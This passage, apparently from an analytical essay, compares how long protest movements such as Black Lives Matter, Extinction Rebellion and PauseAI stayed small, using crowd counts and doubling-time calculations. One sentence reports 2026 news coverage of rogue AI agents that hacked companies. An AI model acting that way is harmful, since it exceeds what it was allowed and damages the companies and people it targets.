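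The political scientist Deva Woodly told the *Times* that the organisation had given new activists materials and guidance. If so, the almost seven years since the hashtag were useful preparation. Other explanations in the same article have little to do with organisers. Millions of people had seen the video of Floyd's death, the pandemic had left many at home with time to spare, sports leagues had endorsed the cause, and Americans had become used to protesting during the Trump years.

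In one poll, half of those who said they had protested said it was their first time, so the crowds of 2020 can't have been mainly people returning from 2014. Nearly 95% of the counties with a protest were majority white. The *Times* contrasts this with earlier Black Lives Matter protests, though most American counties are majority white. In its first six years, the movement may have done more to make its slogan and issue familiar than to bring together the people who eventually marched.

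### Surviving at low activity

Sociologists call a quiet period of this kind abeyance. *Abeyance* (Taylor and Crossley, 2022) describes it as a holding pattern in which a movement keeps itself going in a hostile political climate and so connects one period of mobilisation with the next. Verta Taylor developed the idea in a 1989 study of the American women's movement between 1945 and the 1960s.

Taylor's main case was the National Woman's Party, which had campaigned for women's suffrage. It had 60,000 members in the last years before the campaign succeeded in 1920. By 1945 it had about 4,000 members and by 1952 only 1,400, and it listed 200 of them as active. The press attacked feminism, and a widely quoted 1947 book described feminists as severe neurotics. According to Taylor, the party was the only organisation that still called itself feminist.

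The party stayed small partly because of the hostile climate, but also because its leader, Alice Paul, and the people around her wanted a small elite and refused to let state branches expand. Disputes over this in 1947 and 1953 drove more members out. One member wrote that no mass appeal would ever bring in the kind of woman the party needed. A policy like that prevents growth, though it may help a group survive, because people who have given their lives to a cause don't leave when it becomes unpopular.

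The party still had some influence. Its members played an important part in creating a presidential commission on the status of women in 1961, and in getting Congress to add sex to the ban on job discrimination in the Civil Rights Act of 1964. When activists founded the National Organization for Women two years later, four of the ten people who signed its original statement of purpose belonged to the party. But the mass movement grew mostly in newer organisations, more than forty years after the party's peak.

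Abeyance describes few of the small groups that hope to grow. Taylor and Crossley define it in relation to an earlier peak, and a group that has never been large has no earlier mobilisation to preserve. The term fits Black Lives Matter after 2014 but not in its first year. Abeyance is also hard to recognise while it is happening. In 1952 a party with 200 active members looked much like one about to disappear, and only the revival of feminism in the 1960s showed that it had been in abeyance. Even then, a single case can't prove that the revival depended on the party, and six of the ten signatories weren't members.

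### Zero Hour and the march before the strikes

Jamie Margolin, a school student from Seattle, founded the climate group Zero Hour in 2017 with a few other young activists, most of them students of colour. The group lobbied Congress on 19 July 2018 and marched in Washington two days later. Hundreds of young people came despite the rain, according to Waging Nonviolence's *How the youth-led climate strikes became a global mass movement* (2019), and the march attracted a lot of press coverage. Students held other events around the country. Thirty days after the march, Greta Thunberg began her strike in Stockholm, and by the following March more than a million people were striking on a single day.

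Several of the usual explanations for the success of the school strikes also apply to Zero Hour. Waging Nonviolence cites extreme weather, a climate movement that had learned to coordinate protests across continents, and the example of March for Our Lives. Zero Hour had all three, and it was based in the country where that march had just taken place. The article also credits Thunberg's blunt speeches to world leaders, which do set her apart, but the strikes had already broken out by the time her speech at the UN summit in Poland made her famous.

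The form of the protest seems a better explanation. To join Zero Hour's march, a teenager had to get to Washington or one of the other events on particular days in the summer holidays, whereas a pupil could copy the school strike where they lived on any Friday in term. But the two groups also differed in other ways, including their country and best-known spokesperson, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the tactic.

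Zero Hour's turnout also understates its contribution. Its Washington march was at least one influence on Thunberg, who had read about the group online and followed Margolin on social media. Waging Nonviolence traces the global strikes back to the march, but this may overstate its role, since Thunberg has said she got the idea of striking from the pupils in Parkland. Margolin later began striking from school regularly. People who take up a more successful group's tactic add to that group's numbers, which makes their own group look smaller.

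### Just Stop Oil: famous without a crowd

Just Stop Oil started with more of the features of an earlier success, Extinction Rebellion. It emerged in Britain in February 2022 as an offshoot of Extinction Rebellion and other climate groups, according to The Week's *Why Just Stop Oil finally stopped*. Roger Hallam helped to found both groups, and members of both broke the law openly and accepted arrest. Just Stop Oil's single demand was that the government stop approving new oil and gas projects. Its members threw soup on Van Gogh's *Sunflowers*, smashed the glass protecting the Magna Carta and sprayed orange powder paint on Stonehenge, according to CNN's 2025 report on the group's announcement that it would stop.

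The publicity didn't bring a mass turnout. On 26 April 2025, several hundred Just Stop Oil supporters marched from Parliament to the oil company Shell's headquarters, in what the group had said a month earlier would be its last action (AFP's *Just Stop Oil activist group holds final march* (2025)). The group told LBC (2025) that police had arrested 3,300 people at its protests since 2022 and that more than 180 had served time in jail. Far more people had therefore risked arrest than came to a peaceful farewell march. Extinction Rebellion's protests of April 2019 led to 1,148 arrests in eleven days, about a third of Just Stop Oil's total for three years.

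One reason for Just Stop Oil's low turnout is that its founders didn't design it for crowds. The pandemic had made mass gatherings impossible, and some of Extinction Rebellion's leaders then turned to methods that a small number of committed activists could carry out (e-mc2.gr's *Extinction Rebellion may have gone quiet*). World Socialist Movement's *Just Stop Oil*, a critical article, quotes a book in which Hallam argued that only a few people needed to rise up, provided most others were willing to go along. Extinction Rebellion, by contrast, had set out to mobilise 3.5% of the population. Two people throwing soup in a gallery can make news around the world, but sympathetic visitors can't easily join them, as passers-by could at Extinction Rebellion's blockades.

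Joining had also become riskier. In 2022 Parliament passed a law giving the police new powers over demonstrations, which e-mc2.gr's *What next for climate activism* describes as a direct response to Extinction Rebellion's mass protests. Human Rights Watch (2026) also attributes Britain's tighter protest laws partly to disruptive protests by Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil. Courts later sent Hallam and four other activists to prison for years over a plan to block the motorway around London. Someone considering joining Just Stop Oil in 2023 therefore faced greater risks than someone who walked onto Waterloo Bridge in 2018. This weakens the comparison between the two groups and suggests that a movement's success can make things harder for the next one.

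Accounts of why the group stopped also differ. In a statement printed in full in The Canary's *Just Stop Oil* (2025), the group said that an end to new oil and gas had become government policy and called itself one of the most successful civil resistance campaigns in recent history. Some onlookers told LBC that policing and prosecutions had forced it to give up. Graeme Hayes, a sociologist who had followed the group for years, wasn't surprised. He thought that such groups aren't made to last, because constant conflict exhausts their members, and that Extinction Rebellion and Insulate Britain, another offshoot, had followed the same course. These explanations are compatible, since a tired group with members in prison has good reason to declare victory when the government adopts its demand, whether or not its protests caused the change.

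Just Stop Oil resumed protesting on 2 September 2026, when it blocked a road outside Parliament during Andy Burnham's first session of prime minister's questions. Huck's *Just Stop Oil holds first protest in 17 months* (2026) describes the action as a protest against new drilling. Socialist Worker's *Just Stop Oil returns, data centre campaign hots up* (2026) also covered the group's return. The group evidently no longer regarded its original demand as safe.

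### Gamson's 53 groups

To find out how often protest groups grow, researchers need a sample of groups chosen without regard to how they turned out, not just a handful of cases. The best-known attempt is *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), in which the sociologist William Gamson studied 53 American groups that had challenged those in power between 1800 and 1945. He wanted a representative sample, including failures. *The outcomes of social movements* (Giugni, 1994) reviews the study and the long argument that followed.

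Even a careful historical sample can include only groups that left enough evidence to study, so it probably misses the smallest and shortest-lived ones, such as a dozen neighbours who met for one winter in 1840 and then gave up. Critics also objected that trade unions made up a large share of the sample. Unions can recruit at a workplace and bargain for their members, so their histories may be a poor guide to how a climate or peace group would fare.

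Gamson asked whether each group's opponents came to accept it as a legitimate representative of the people it spoke for, and whether those people gained anything new during the campaign or soon afterwards. He called the outcome a full response if a group achieved both, co-optation if it won acceptance without gains, pre-emption if it won gains without acceptance, and collapse if it achieved neither. None of these outcomes measures size, so a group could count as a success with a few thousand members or as a failure with a hundred thousand.

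The study therefore can't show how long groups usually stay small. Several critics complained that it neglected time in general, because it compared the groups' features with their final results and left out most of what happened in between. The sample is also too small for precise estimates. If half of 53 randomly chosen groups had some feature, the true share among all such groups could plausibly be up to 13 percentage points higher or lower.

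Gamson's findings about success are still of some use. Groups did better if they had a single demand, offered members-only benefits, had a centralised and bureaucratic organisation, and avoided splits. Groups that used violence also tended to succeed, while those targeted by it tended to fail. Gamson published his full data, so other researchers could check the results with better statistical methods. Three later analyses mostly supported his conclusion that a group's own characteristics mattered.

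Jack Goldstone, another sociologist, disagreed. In 1980 he reclassified some of Gamson's groups and outcomes and found that organisation and tactics had no effect on whether or when groups succeeded. Groups succeeded when the whole country was in crisis. Giugni calls this the strongest threat to Gamson's results, and Gamson and Goldstone argued about it in print.

Of the research on the sample, Goldstone's result comes closest to addressing how long movements take. If growth works the same way as success, we could infer little about how well a group is organised from how long it stayed small, because even a well-organised group would have to wait for a crisis. Black Lives Matter in 2014 and 2020 would fit that account. Zero Hour fits it less well, since it had the same summer of extreme weather and the same UN climate report as the movements that took off. But Goldstone studied when groups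 succeeded, and success may depend on a crisis even if growth does not.

### Places where no movement began

*Movement Emergence and Success*, a later study, started with grievances instead of groups, examining 20 communities that faced proposals for risky projects. Only one produced a movement, though forty years of theory would lead researchers to expect opposition in such places. The movement was tame and short-lived, and 24 of the 28 protests in the study took place in that community, with no arrests.

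One in 20 is 5%, but with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from almost zero to about 25%. The figure also describes a stage before a group starts to grow. Most of these places had no movement at all, so even a complete list of failed groups would leave out most of the occasions when people had a reason to protest but didn't.

To estimate a new group's chances of becoming large, researchers would have to list groups as they were founded, including those that later folded, and record the size of each one every year. Neither study did this, and no large dataset of this kind seems to exist. The closest substitute is the near-complete record of demonstrations in Washington that Biggs used, in which only 1% drew more than 10,000 people. But that record covers individual protests, and a large movement also holds many small ones, so the share of groups that ever draw a large crowd could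 be well above or well below 1%.

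## The protests for a pause in AI development, 2023 to 2026

Unlike Fridays for Future or Just Stop Oil, PauseAI is a movement whose outcome nobody yet knows. People recorded the size of its smallest protests without knowing whether anyone would ever care. But organisers supplied many of the counts, several protests have no known figure, and reports of the largest one give different figures.

### From two people to a few dozen

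PauseAI's first protest, in Brussels in May 2023, reportedly drew only a handful of people. The first in London was smaller. In Foot's *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (2026), Joseph Miller, now the director of PauseAI UK, says that only he and the organiser, Alistair Stewart, turned up outside the office of the AI company Google DeepMind.

PauseAI planned coordinated protests for 21 October 2023. *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, an announcement posted the day before, listed seven places in six countries, including London, The Hague, San Francisco, Boston and Melbourne. Nobody seems to have published a total turnout. If each place drew 20 people, about the number who came to a London protest the next month, the total would have been about 140.

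Growth over the following year and a half was slow. *One Year of PauseAI UK* (Miller, 2026) reports that the chapter's largest protest before about June 2025 drew fewer than 50 people. Successive protests in San Francisco reportedly drew 25 to 40. In June 2025 the British chapter returned to DeepMind's office, accusing the company of breaking its safety commitments. PauseAI called this the largest AI safety protest ever, though Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* puts the crowd at a few dozen, and a commenter on *One Year of PauseAI UK* at about 75.

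### The joint march of February 2026

On 28 February 2026 a much larger crowd marched through King's Cross in London, past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. PauseAI UK organised the march with several other groups, mainly Pull the Plug, a new British campaign against the harm AI already does.

Transformer estimated that 300 people were there at the peak. Pull the Plug's figure of 500 covers the whole day, including an assembly after the march where people discussed their fears about AI, so both figures could be right. PauseAI (2026) reported more than 300 marchers in a press release. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), a volunteer who took part recalls "thousands", which is almost certainly wrong, since the organisers had an incentive to claim a large crowd and still claimed far fewer.

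Even the figure of 300 is rough. Miller later said that the crowd had grown too big for anyone to see all at once, and that he usually counts the most people present at one time, not everyone who joined. He also told the press on the day that every PauseAI protest was bigger than the last, but by his own later account, a protest in February 2025 had been smaller than earlier ones.

The march reached people outside the small group that follows AI policy. Transformer's reporter asked some marchers about that week's main AI story, a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon, and they hadn't been following it. Some marchers were illustrators angry about companies copying their work, and many brought up data centres and their water use.

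### Sign-ups and volunteers in September 2026

PauseAI got something like a trigger event in September 2026, when British newspapers were reporting on rogue AI agents that had hacked companies and on researchers who thought AI might kill everyone. IBTimes UK's *10% Chance of Extinction* (2026) cites Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance of that at more than 10% within the next decade. Foot describes the warning as a 10% chance by the end of the decade, which was about four years away. Miller credited the change in mood to Jacob Coxon, who had told the public that AI researchers sincerely believed in the danger.

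Foot wrote on 18 September that tens of thousands of people had signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign in recent days. He gives no source for the number and doesn't say whether they had joined a mailing list, signed a petition or become members. PauseAI UK also protested outside Downing Street that week, on Tuesday according to Foot and on Wednesday according to IBTimes UK. On Thursday, another group rallied outside Dreamforce, a large technology conference in San Francisco (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). The size of these crowds is unclear, so the sign-ups are the only recorded evidence of a surge.

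Sign-ups for a campaign predict turnout poorly. Tens of thousands of people, meaning at least 20,000, signed up in September, but PauseAI UK's next big march, in November, drew about 1,000 at most. Even if every marcher had signed up in September, which is very unlikely, no more than 5% of the new supporters came. Registrations for a particular protest predict attendance much better. More than 100 people registered for the protest at DeepMind in June 2025, and perhaps 75 came. For the February 2026 march, 227 people registered with PauseAI, and its contingent numbered at least 150.

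PauseAI seems to be a small organisation, judging by its other figures. In September 2025 it reported over 600 members and chapters in 13 countries, and more than 700 people had signed its public statement. By the following February it described itself as active in more than 14 countries, so it had hardly spread to new countries while its London crowds were growing. Its national groups are also loosely connected. The American organisation is fully independent, and the European chapters were becoming separate legal bodies that raise their own money.

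In June 2026 Miller estimated that PauseAI UK had about 20 volunteers who each did more than three hours of behind-the-scenes work a month, and perhaps 100 who would fairly reliably come to an event when asked. The surge reported three months later was at least 200 times the size of the second group. A team that small would have struggled to contact all the newcomers, let alone give them something to do, as the Sunrise Movement did with its mass calls.

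Miller hopes for 10,000 dedicated volunteers, each giving about five hours a month. He put the chance of reaching that number before AI transforms society at about 20% with the staff he had, and about 50% with a staff of ten. Growing from 20 volunteers to 10,000 takes nine doublings, or just over five years if the number doubles every seven months. Money was a more immediate problem. The chapter cost about £100,000 a year to run, PauseAI's international body could fund it only until the end of June 2026, and a public appeal had raised about £5,000 by 11 June. The chapter evidently kept going, since it organised its largest march five months later.

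### The marches of autumn 2026

The next large action was in the United States, where a new organisation called Irreplaceable held a walkout in 50 cities and college campuses on 20 October to demand a freeze on AI development. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unions had launched the organisation in August. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, no more than had come to protests there in earlier years. If each of the 50 places had drawn two dozen people, the total would have been about 1,200, more than at any march in London. But San Francisco may not have been typical, and no national count seems to exist.

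On Saturday 21 November, protesters on PauseAI UK's march walked from the BBC's headquarters in central London to the entrance of Downing Street. *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, an article in the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS, puts the turnout at about a thousand people, most of them young. Mills gives the same figure and adds that PauseAI described the march as its largest yet. Neither gives a source for the count, and both may be repeating the organisers' figure. Anadolu Ajansı's report from London, which includes photographs, gives a lower figure, in the hundreds.

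The reports don't necessarily conflict. A crowd of 800 or 900 would fit both "hundreds" and "about a thousand", and would be by far the largest that PauseAI has drawn. But there is no independent count, so the march may not have been much bigger than February's.

Two weeks later, on 5 December, Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug led another march along the same route. Mills reports that hundreds of demonstrators walked behind giant heads of the technology executives Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, and that no one had been arrested by mid-afternoon. A Telugu news report, *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం* (Kumar, 2026), confirms the organisers and the route. The two marches had different organisers and demands, though they are easy to confuse.

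| Date | Place | People |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Brussels | a handful |
| May 2023 | London | 2 |
| November 2023 | London | about 20 |
| May 2024 | London | about 20 |
| June 2025 | London | a few dozen to about 75 |
| 28 February 2026 | London, joint march | about 300 at the peak, 500 over the day |
| 20 October 2026 | San Francisco, one of 50 places | about 24 |
| 21 November 2026 | London, PauseAI UK | hundreds, or about 1,000 |
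| 5 December 2026 | London, Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug | hundreds |

None of this yet amounts to a breakout, which requires tenfold growth. The rise from 300 people in February to 1,000 in November is 3.3-fold, or 6.7-fold counting only PauseAI's half of the February march.

### Protesters for a pause and protesters against present harms

PauseAI's main worry is future AI that humans can't control. It wants governments to sign a treaty that stops the training of the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. In 2025 the group dropped the word "temporary" from this demand because some supporters felt it implied that the problem would soon be solved.

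Pull the Plug has other priorities. Harry Atkinson, who used to work in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, set it up in late 2025. It wants citizens' assemblies to make legally binding decisions about how AI should develop. In its call for the December march, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, the group lists misinformation, surveillance, the use of copyrighted work and the spread of data centres. It asks for regulation and democratic oversight but doesn't mention a pause. People signing up could choose to march in a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc, so the organisers evidently hoped to draw on existing movements.

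Some groups are harder to classify. Irreplaceable demands a freeze, which is close to PauseAI's position, but a placard at its San Francisco rally read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Other groups campaign only against particular building projects. On the weekend of the February march, Global Action Plan, an environmental organisation, coordinated several demonstrations around Britain against data centres. The figure of 300 doesn't include them.

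Individual protesters often hold both kinds of concern. Anadolu Ajansı's *Londra'daki yapay zeka etkinliğinde "yapay zeka insanlardan çalıyor" eylemi* reports that a member of Pull the Plug interrupted a panel discussion in London in September. She told the speakers that people were afraid of a 10% chance of extinction and of data centres causing drought across two-thirds of the country. The Extinction Rebellion volunteer who marched in February wrote that the marchers had been asking for a pause. Nobody surveyed the crowds, so they can't be divided accurately by motive.

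The growth curve depends on which protests one counts. Marches that PauseAI called in support of a pause grew from about 150 people in February to as many as 1,000 in November, the last in that series. A series of all large AI protests in London starts higher, at 300, and falls back to hundreds in December. A different coalition held the smaller December march, so the drop does not show that the movement had already peaked. The November and December marches were within two weeks of each other and may also have competed for the same people.

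Joint marches also make growth rates harder to interpret. A group can double its crowd by marching with a partner of equal size, but doubling it again this way would take a partner as large as the two combined. Much of the jump in February 2026 was due to Pull the Plug, and that part is weak evidence of how fast support for a pause was growing.

### Does attendance double every seven months?

Miller claimed in June 2026 that attendance at PauseAI UK's protests had grown "(very) roughly" exponentially, doubling about every seven months since the chapter began. He illustrated the growth with a chart.

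The figure is easy to reproduce. About 20 people came to the London protest of November 2023 and about 300 to the march of February 2026, a little over 27 months later. That fifteenfold rise is 3.9 doublings, or one about every seven months. But the result depends heavily on the choice of counts. The table includes the later rise to 1,000, which happened after Miller made his claim.

| From | To | Doubling time |
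|---|---|---|
| 2 people, May 2023 | 300, February 2026 | 4.6 months |
| 20, November 2023 | 300, February 2026 | about 7 months |
| 20, November 2023 | 150, February 2026 | about 9.5 months |
| 300, February 2026 | 1,000, November 2026 | 5.0 months |
| 500, February 2026 | 1,000, November 2026 | 8.7 months |
| 150, February 2026 | 1,000, November 2026 | 3.2 months |

The figure of 150 is PauseAI's share of the February march. The row starting from 500 compares everyone who came during one day with what was probably a count of a single march, so it probably understates growth. The row starting from 150 assumes that everyone in November came for PauseAI, so it may overstate growth.

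A commenter whom Miller addressed as Michael raised several of these problems under *One Year of PauseAI UK*. Turnout had been the same in November 2023 and May 2024, and surprisingly low in February 2025. The latest point on the chart included Pull the Plug's supporters as well as PauseAI's. Counting only PauseAI's, Michael estimated turnout at roughly 20, 20, 40 and 150 people over two and a half years, which didn't clearly show exponential growth. The 40 is hard to reconcile with Michael's own guess of 75 for June 2025, and Michael warned that the comment was written quickly and might contain errors. The objection holds with either number, because most of the growth came in the last eight months.

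Miller called the comments "basically valid" and wrote that he hadn't meant people to take seven months seriously as a specific number. He thought the chart showed that protests were growing at an accelerating rate. But he also thought 150 was too low for PauseAI's share of the February march, because many people had come in support of both groups and PauseAI had collected more sign-ups than Pull the Plug. He added that sign-ups for PauseAI alone had followed a similar trend.

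The protests seem to have been growing. The counts rose from two people to 20, then several dozen, then at least 150, which is a clear increase even if each count is badly off. It is less certain that growth was accelerating, because that depends on the last count, which the joint march affected most.

The November march is a partial test because it took place after Miller had published the claim. If turnout had doubled every seven months from 300 in February, the march would have drawn about 710 people. A turnout of 1,000 would exceed that pace and "hundreds" would be consistent with it, so we can't tell from the reports whether the claim held. September's news probably also brought people who wouldn't have come otherwise. If so, the turnout reflects the public's response to a few weeks of alarming headlines more than a steady trend.

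The Crowd Counting Consortium's rules for combining reports would not help either. For November they give 600, the midpoint of 200 (for "hundreds") and 1,000. For February, Anadolu Ajansı also wrote of hundreds and the Extinction Rebellion volunteer wrote of thousands (counted as 2,000), so the midpoint is 1,100. By that method, PauseAI's protests would appear to have shrunk by almost half during 2026, but only because one marcher exaggerated the February turnout.

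Miller attributes the growth to advances in AI. He imagines people spread along a bell curve by how much evidence they need before they worry about AI that surpasses humans. As AI improves, more of them become worried. In Foot's article, he compares the protests' growth to the curve of AI progress. PauseAI's newsletter of September 2025 had reported that the length of software tasks AI could complete was also doubling every seven months, and perhaps faster by then. The match is striking, but it proves little because the doubling time for protests varies so much with the counts used.

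A bell curve also doesn't produce a constant doubling time. Suppose the evidence for danger grows in equal steps, each one standard deviation of the curve. The step from four standard deviations below the average to three raises the worried share of the population from 0.003% to 0.13%, a 43-fold increase. The next step raises it 17-fold, and the one after that only sevenfold. Growth would be very fast at first and then slow down, unless the evidence kept arriving faster. Miller himself says that worried people don't automatically march.

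He attributed the poor turnout in February 2025 to having been busy and putting far less work into that protest than into others, and wrote that attendance always depends strongly on the effort spent organising. He began spending most of his time on PauseAI UK around June 2025, just before the period of fastest growth. PauseAI announced a grant from the Future of Life Institute that September and began hiring. Some of the growth in turnout may therefore have come from more hours of organising. Such growth would continue at the same rate only if the chapter kept adding staff and volunteers, and in June 2026 it had barely enough money for those it already had.

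Small differences in doubling time have large effects over several years. A movement of 1,000 people that doubles every five months reaches 100,000 in just under three years, while one that doubles every 8.7 months takes almost five.

Miller doesn't expect steady doubling to produce a mass movement by itself. In his most hopeful scenario, protests keep growing until a serious but survivable AI disaster frightens the public, and PauseAI UK then calls a march of a million people. Michael calculated that doubling every seven months would bring the protests to about 10,000 people by February 2029, so the disaster would have to make the crowd a hundred times larger. He gave the doubling a 50% chance of continuing and such a disaster a 10% chance of happening, which makes the march about 5% likely. Miller thought 30% was a better guess for the disaster, which would raise the chance of the march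 to 15% if the estimate for continued doubling stayed at 50%.

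## The cases compared: how long each movement was small

PauseAI took about three and a half years to bring roughly 1,000 people onto the street. Whether that is unusually slow depends partly on which start dates are used for the other movements.

In the table, each cell under a crowd size gives the number of months the movement took to reach that size, counted from the precursor's start, from the group's founding and from its first public action, in that order. A dash means there is no clear date to count from. An empty cell means no known report puts the movement at that size.

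| Movement | Precursor's start | Founding | First public action | Months to 1,000 | Months to 10,000 | Months to 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Kings (from 50501) | late 2016 (Indivisible) | late January 2025 | 5 February 2025 | 98 / under 1 / 0 | 100 / 2 / 2 | 100 / 2 / 2 |
| March for Our Lives | January 2017 (Women's March) | February 2018 | 14 March 2018 | 14 / 1 / 0 | 14 / 1 / 0 | 14 / 1 / 0 |
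| Fridays for Future | November 2015 (student climate strike) | 20 August 2018 | 20 August 2018 | 36 / 3 / 3 | 36 / 3 / 3 | 39 / 7 / 7 |
| Extinction Rebellion | early 2016 (Rising Up!) | April 2018 | 31 August 2018 | 33 / 6 to 7 / 2 | 87 / 60 / 56 | |
| Black Lives Matter | – | July 2013 | summer 2013 | – / 13 / 13 | unknown | – / 83 / 83 |
| Sunrise Movement | late 2015 to mid-2016 (planning) | April 2017 | April 2017 | 29 to 38 / 20 / 20 | | |
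| PauseAI | March 2023 (open letter) | April or May 2023 | May 2023 | 44 / 42 / 42 | | |
| Just Stop Oil | April 2018 (Extinction Rebellion) | February 2022 | 2022 | | | |
| Zero Hour | – | 2017 | July 2018 | | | |

Several entries are approximate. Fridays for Future's totals cover a week instead of a day, and it may have passed 100,000 some time before March 2019. Extinction Rebellion's entry for 10,000 relies on the organisers' estimate for four days in April 2023. Reports of its 2019 blockades give turnout only as "thousands", so it may have reached 10,000 much sooner. Black Lives Matter may have passed 10,000 in late 2014, but nobody seems to have added up its turnout day by day. The PauseAI figures come from Mills, and using Anadolu Ajansı's count of the same march would leave the group's row empty.

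### How the order changes with the starting date

No Kings and March for Our Lives reached 1,000 people within weeks of their founding. Fridays for Future took about three months and Extinction Rebellion about six. Black Lives Matter and Sunrise took between one and two years. PauseAI took 42 months, twice as long as Sunrise, the next slowest. The American walkout of 20 October 2026 may also have drawn more than 1,000 people across its 50 locations, but counting it would shorten PauseAI's time by only a month.

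By that age, most of the other movements were past their first peak. Fridays for Future held its largest strikes 13 months after Greta Thunberg's first sit-in, and Sunrise peaked 34 months after its launch. PauseAI was older than either when it drew its largest crowd. That could mean it is growing late or that it will stay small, and we can't tell which from crowd sizes alone.

Counting from the first public action changes little, except that Extinction Rebellion moves ahead of Fridays for Future. Extinction Rebellion's founders had recruited for months beforehand, whereas Thunberg started alone.

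Counting from the precursor changes the order far more. No Kings drops from first place to last, at 98 months, replacing PauseAI as the slowest. But these counts don't all measure how long a movement was small, since No Kings' precursor, Indivisible, was itself small for only a few weeks. Almost any movement can also be made to look slow by choosing an old enough precursor. March for Our Lives took 14 months counting from the Women's March, but the figure would be many years counting from the older campaign for gun control.

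The precursor date is most useful for Extinction Rebellion and Sunrise, whose founders were already working on the same project by then. If their small periods are counted from that date, PauseAI's 44 months are only about 15% to 50% longer. This comparison is more favorable to PauseAI, perhaps too favorable, because Sunrise's founders spent much of the added time planning in private, while PauseAI was inviting strangers to protests from its first weeks.

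Reaching 1,000 people didn't always lead to much larger crowds. March for Our Lives passed all three sizes on the same day. No Kings took two months to grow from 1,000 to 100,000, Fridays for Future took at most three and a half, and Black Lives Matter took almost six years. Extinction Rebellion and Sunrise never reached 100,000. No movement in the table that took more than about three months to reach 1,000 people reached 100,000 within five years of its founding.

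### Conditions that differed between fast and slow cases

The clearest trigger events preceded March for Our Lives and the two large waves of Black Lives Matter. Yet equally shocking events have drawn much smaller responses. The killing of Eric Garner in July 2014 hardly increased use of the Black Lives Matter hashtag, and the 2022 shooting in Uvalde brought out far fewer marchers than the Parkland shooting. Three movements took off just after the UN climate report of October 2018, but Zero Hour, which was also active that autumn, was not one of them. The alarming news of September 2026 brought PauseAI UK the surge of sign-ups that Foot reported, but Torrez put attendance at that week's rally outside the Dreamforce conference in San Francisco at only about two dozen.

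People's existing beliefs probably matter more than the size of the shock. March for Our Lives and No Kings could call on people who already agreed with them. PauseAI's argument is newer to most people, and the group isn't putting much effort into spreading it. In *One Year of PauseAI UK*, Joseph Miller writes that other organisations already spend heavily on mass communication. PauseAI UK instead wants to be the group people find once they start to worry. This is a reasonable plan for a small staff, but it makes the timing of the group's growth depend largely on events it doesn't control.

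Ready-made networks set the three fastest movements apart most clearly. Pupils could ask a whole class to strike, and the Women's March and Indivisible had contacts in hundreds of towns. PauseAI has nothing comparable. Miller points out that London has hundreds of AI safety researchers, which may help explain why its AI protests have consistently been larger than those elsewhere. PauseAI has begun to build a network, and about 60 volunteers from around the world came to its first training conference in June 2025.

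The fastest-growing movements also had actions that people could copy where they lived. Most people who joined March for Our Lives did so outside Washington. People had to travel to the capital for Zero Hour's main event, and they had to be willing to go to prison for Just Stop Oil's best-known actions. PauseAI's protests are legal and inexpensive, so in principle they are easy to copy. But many have taken place outside the offices of AI companies, and most towns don't have such offices.

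Experienced founders were more common among the slower movements. A 15-year-old pupil, a group of school students and an anonymous Reddit user started the three fastest ones, while experienced activists founded Extinction Rebellion, Sunrise and Just Stop Oil. The fast movements may have relied on the experience of older organisations, which helped the Parkland students within weeks and joined 50501 within months. Another possible explanation is that hardly anyone records the failures of beginners. Thousands of teenagers and Reddit users may have called for protests that nobody attended, whereas a new group led by well-known activists is more likely to get some coverage even if it stays small.

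Nine movements are too few to separate the effects of these conditions. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, so most combinations don't occur among the nine cases. The conditions also overlap. For example, schools gave Fridays for Future both a network and a place where the action was easy to copy. The safest conclusion is that the fast movements had several advantages at once, and that PauseAI has so far had fewer of them.

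### Slow successes and the odds for a small group

Supporters of a small movement can truthfully point out that seven people blocked Tower Bridge a year before Extinction Rebellion's launch. Examples like this help show how often successful movements were once small, but a volunteer or donor can't use them to estimate how often small movements later succeed, because they leave out the groups that stayed small. This survivorship bias makes the two frequencies easier to confuse.

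Suppose that activists found 100 groups. Five grow large within three years, five grow large later and 90 never do. Half of the ten successes were slow, so anyone reading their histories would learn that a slow start is perfectly normal. But at the end of year three, 95 groups are still small and only five of them will ever grow:

chance of later success = late successes / (late successes + groups that never grow) = 5 / (5 + 90) ≈ 5%

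At founding, the chance was 10%. Three small years have therefore roughly halved it, even though half of all successes had three small years.

The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. Exactly half of the successes in each row of the next table are slow.

| Grow early | Grow after year three | Never grow | Chance for a group still small at year three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 98 | 1% |
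| 5 | 5 | 90 | 5% |
| 30 | 30 | 40 | 43% |

A historian who studied only the large movements would see the same pattern in all three cases. The historian would also need to know how many groups never grew to tell a 1% chance of growth from a 43% chance.

The example also treats a group that dissolved after one winter like one that is still holding protests. Suppose that 60 of the 90 unsuccessful groups had disbanded by the end of year three. Then 35 small groups would remain, and five of them would later grow. Each would have a 14% chance, higher than at founding, so survival can be a sign that a group will grow. PauseAI has survived and drawn larger crowds over time, so its chance is probably higher than the chance for all groups that were small at year three. Survival isn't always a sign of coming growth, however. The National Woman's Party lasted for decades partly because its leaders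 didn't want many members.

Six of the movements compared, leaving out PauseAI, reached 1,000 people, and none took longer than 20 months from its founding. This is only weak evidence that slow successes are rare. If a third of all successful movements took more than three years, six chosen at random would still include no slow one about 9% of the time, since (2/3)^6 ≈ 0.09. These six also weren't chosen at random, because several are famous for how quickly they grew.

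A long small phase is also stronger evidence about a group's prospects if groups differ a lot to begin with. If every group had the same fixed chance of taking off each year, three years without success would not change a group's chance in the fourth. But if some groups have a much better cause or plan than others, the promising ones tend to take off early, and those still small are increasingly the weak ones. Someone who thinks growth is mostly luck therefore has less reason to worry about a group's small years than someone who thinks it depends mainly on the group.

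### Large associations and their founding dates

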